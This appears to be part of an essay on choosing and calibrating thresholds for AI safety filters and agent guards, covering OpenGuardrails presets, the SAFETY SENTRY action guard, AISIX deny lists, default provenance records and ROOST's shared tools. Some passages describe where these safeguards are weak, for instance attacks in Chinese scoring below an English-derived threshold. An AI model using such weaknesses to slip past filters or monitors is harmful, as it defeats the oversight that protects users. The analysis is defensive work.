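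In their paper on OpenGuardrails, Wang and Li (2025) criticise Qwen3Guard for forcing deployers to accept or reject all controversial content together. Their tool lets an administrator select categories and set any threshold from 0 to 1. The paper also lists three sensitivity presets: "low" at 0.3, "medium" at 0.5 and "high" at 0.7.

These names are easy to misread because they describe the threshold, and the "low" threshold makes the filter most sensitive. An administrator who wanted high sensitivity and picked "high" (0.7) would get the most permissive preset. Wang and Li don't explain the three numbers either. If the scores are calibrated, a threshold of 0.3 is appropriate when a miss is about 2.3 times as bad as a wrong block. If the people running a service for users at risk of suicide consider a miss nine times as bad, they need a threshold of 0.1, which is below all three presets.

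Named levels make the choice easier but not better informed. They would help more if each name described the level's effects, such as "misses about 1 in 10 attacks and blocks about 1 in 20 harmless messages in our tests". Even then, most people would probably leave the setting on "medium", so the maintainer would still have to choose one default for them.

### Calibrating for each deployment

Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, show how far the best threshold can move between uses of one model. Their guard reviews each action that an AI agent proposes and decides whether to execute it, ask the user or refuse. It refuses whenever that is the most probable decision, whatever the threshold. For the remaining actions it calculates

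q = p_execute / (p_execute + p_ask),

where the two values are the probabilities it gives to executing and asking. The action goes ahead if q is at or above the threshold. A higher threshold therefore means more caution, the reverse of a content filter.

The researchers looked for the "balanced" threshold, which minimises the sum of two error rates: how often the guard asks when it should have gone ahead, and how often it goes ahead when it should have asked. Across all the test data, this threshold was 0.68, with both error rates near 5%. The balanced threshold varied widely between services.

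| Service | Risk, as the researchers rank it | Balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Vaultwarden, which stores passwords | High | 0.78 |
| NocoDB, which manages databases | Medium | 0.50 |
| Zammad, which handles support tickets | Low | 0.38 |

Suppose an action has a q of 0.6. With the individual thresholds, the guard asks the user before acting in the password service but not in the other two. With the overall threshold of 0.68, it asks in all three.

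Chen and colleagues conclude that riskier services need more cautious thresholds. This is sensible, but these numbers don't demonstrate it. The balanced threshold gives both error rates equal weight in every service, so it doesn't reflect how much worse a leaked password is than a misfiled ticket. The thresholds differ because the guard's scores are distributed differently in each service. Their order matches the ranking of risk, but with only three services that could be a coincidence. An operator who gave more weight to a leaked password would set the threshold above 0.78.

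The best threshold for each service is also uncertain. The test set had 688 records from eight services of this kind, an average of 86 each, so a few borderline cases could shift a service's best threshold noticeably. The researchers did check the overall threshold by choosing it again on separate data, and they got 0.65 instead of 0.68, with similar error rates.

Their test on an email service that the guard had never seen is stronger evidence for local calibration. At 0.68, the guard stopped to ask in 16.5% of the cases where it should have gone ahead, about three times the rate on familiar services.

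The main objection is that somebody has to calibrate the threshold. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that operators set it by hand and may need some trial and tuning. But calibration can take less work than labelling a large random sample, because a deployer considering a new threshold only needs to check the messages whose treatment would change.

Suppose a bank's content filter blocks messages that score 0.5 or higher, and the bank is considering lowering the threshold to 0.3. It logs 100,000 messages and finds 3,000 with scores between the two. Staff label a random 300 of these and judge 15, or 5%, to be harmful. Lowering the threshold would therefore catch about 150 more harmful messages and block about 2,850 more harmless ones, which is worthwhile if a miss is at least 19 times as bad as a wrong block. Given sampling error, the true break-even ratio could be anywhere from about 11 to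 32. A bank that considers a missed scam 100 times as bad as a wrong block would therefore choose 0.3. This method takes an afternoon of labelling and doesn't require calibrated scores.

Tools can make it easier to choose better defaults by recording the data needed to compare them. For each request that its deny list screens, AISIX records the highest similarity to a forbidden example, even if it allows the request. These scores show which allowed requests a lower threshold would catch, which a log of blocked requests alone could not show.

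### Publishing where a default came from

A deployer who won't calibrate could still make a better decision if the default came with a provenance record listing the data behind it, the error rates, the languages, the date and the reason for the choice. Mozilla.ai already asks for part of this when someone submits a benchmark score to its registry. The example below uses API7's results to show what a record could look like for AISIX's old default on a deny list.

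| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | 0.75, still in force in cloud policies that never set a threshold before version 1.0.0 |
| Effect | Blocks a message at least this similar to a forbidden example |
| Test data | For each of five embedding models, 75 attacks and 40 harmless messages |
| Errors in English | Misses at least 38 of the 75 attacks with every model; blocks none of the 40 harmless messages |
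| Languages tested | English and Chinese |
| Date of test | 1 September 2026 |
| Reason for the value | None published; the upgrade kept it to preserve existing behaviour |

A reader can quickly see that this default causes very few complaints and stops fewer than half of the attacks. Many maintainers would find the last row awkward to fill in, but even an entry such as "conventional value, not tested" would be useful because it would stop developers from assuming that somebody had compared the alternatives.

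The record would need the language field even for a tool described as multilingual. API7 tested text-embedding-3-large with an English deny list and found that the median attack score fell from 0.487 to 0.378 when the messages were in Chinese instead of English. The threshold of 0.43 that API7 derived for that model from the English test would catch most of the attacks in English but miss most of them in Chinese.

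Publishing a record of a default's history helps only people who look at it, and some administrators kept LiteLLM's example key despite the warning in its setup file. Putting the record beside the default value in the settings file would reach more people, because anyone who copied the value could copy its history too. Auditors and coding assistants could then read the record even if the developer did not.

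Records can also mislead. A maker can choose a flattering dataset, and a result may not hold for later models or attacks. A record also shows attackers where a filter is weak, but they can already download an open-source filter and test it.

### Looking after the tools together

A record is more believable when someone other than the maker can check it, and a deployer can act on it only if the maker announces changes. Google's switch of the Gemini filter default from "Block some" to "Off" shows how much such a change can matter to people who never touched the setting. A useful notice would give the old and new values, the reason, the expected effect on traffic and the way to keep the old behaviour. API7's upgrade instructions include most of this, such as a warning that a repaired policy may start to block messages it used to let through. As with records, though, the people who most need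 these notices may not read release notes.

Some organisations now give outsiders a way to take part. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a Linux Foundation project, shares tools for securing AI agents. Its website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, has a section for requests for comment, which are documents that engineers traditionally circulate for criticism. Kerravala (2026) reports in *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat* that the alliance introduced guidelines called SAFE in August. It is too early to know whether outside comments will change a default.

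Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), a nonprofit launched in early 2025, goes further and maintains the software itself. Its rules engine, Osprey, came from the chat platform Discord. ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0* reports that Osprey handles more than 50 million events a day at platforms such as Bluesky. ROOST's review tool, Coop, began as a start-up's commercial product. According to ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026), the organisation bought the technology in July 2025, spent months rebuilding it so that others could run it, and released version 1.0 in June 2026. The Digital Public Goods Alliance added Coop to its registry in November.

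ROOST also has a technical design committee and a public roadmap. It says its plans for 2026 included a "shadow mode" in Osprey, which would let a team test a rule before it affects anyone. It also runs a community that shares advice and software for open safety models. In *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) tell deployers to start by asking how accurate a model is on their own policy.

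ROOST has done substantial work in less than two years, but most of it has been sharing tools. It doesn't appear to have published agreed default thresholds, or a common test set from which others could derive them. It would be well placed to publish both, because it is independent of any one model maker and already works with companies that see real abuse.

### Who would pay?

Shared testing takes little time per deployer. If two people each spend a minute on every message in a test set of 10,000, the work takes about 333 hours, or 20 minutes for each of 1,000 deployers. But a deployer can use the results without contributing, so each has a reason to wait for the others.

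So far, large companies and donors have covered much of the cost. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* reports that some big platforms back ROOST. According to the Institute of Global Politics' *ROOST Announces Coop and Osprey*, Discord donated Osprey, and its product policy director called safety tools "a shared foundation" rather than a competitive advantage. In November 2026 OpenAI released a Coop-compatible classifier for child sexual abuse material, which is free to organisations it approves, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026).

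Small companies still pay to run the tools. ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) describes a messaging platform that spends $260 a month on Coop, 60% less than the alternatives would cost, and in the first two weeks found 19 threats to children that it would otherwise have missed. This is a success story from the tool's maintainer, but it suggests small deployers will pay modest sums for safety software that someone else maintains.

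Large platforms that provide funding may prefer defaults that suit products like theirs, and they can stop paying. The EU's secure-by-default duty could bring in more funders from late 2027, if manufacturers find it cheaper to fund common tests of security settings than to run their own. Thresholds for harmful content mostly fall outside that duty, so testing them would still depend on funders' goodwill.

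### Can one shared default beat many local choices?

Ponak and colleagues recall that residents of Scunthorpe, England, couldn't sign up for AOL in 1996 because a profanity filter matched four letters in the town's name. A mistake in a shared rule is repeated everywhere the rule is used. But a shared default only has to be better than the choices people would make locally, which can be careless.

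We can compare them using the hypothetical guard from earlier sections. At a threshold of 0.5, it catches 70% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. At 0.1, it catches 85% and wrongly flags 8%. Suppose 1% of messages are harmful, and a shop considers a miss 20 times as bad as a wrong block, while a counselling service considers it 100 times as bad. The table shows the total harm per 100,000 messages, counting each wrong block as one unit.

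| Deployer | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | 7,980 | 10,920 |
| Counselling service | 31,980 | 22,920 |

The shop should use 0.5 and the counselling service 0.1. If 95 of every 100 deployers are like the shop, and all have equal traffic, the best shared default is 0.5. Local choices would do better only if deployers of both kinds picked the right threshold more than 86% of the time. If 20 of every 100 are like the counselling service, 0.5 is still the best shared default, but deployers need to be right only a little more than about 56% of the time for local choices to do better.

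So a good shared default can easily outperform careless local choices when deployers have similar needs, but its advantage shrinks quickly as those needs diverge. These figures leave out the effort of choosing settings, which is a reason to prefer the shared default. They also leave out the risk of attack, which is a reason to prefer local choices, because a message that gets past one product will get past the others that use the same classifier and settings.

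Maintainers could offer two shared defaults instead of one, which would keep most of the benefit of both a common setting and a setting suited to each product. The installer would ask what the product is for, then set the value to 0.1 for counselling or 0.5 for shops. Developers are far more likely to answer that question correctly than to pick the right number, and the maintainer would need only one test set to support both values.
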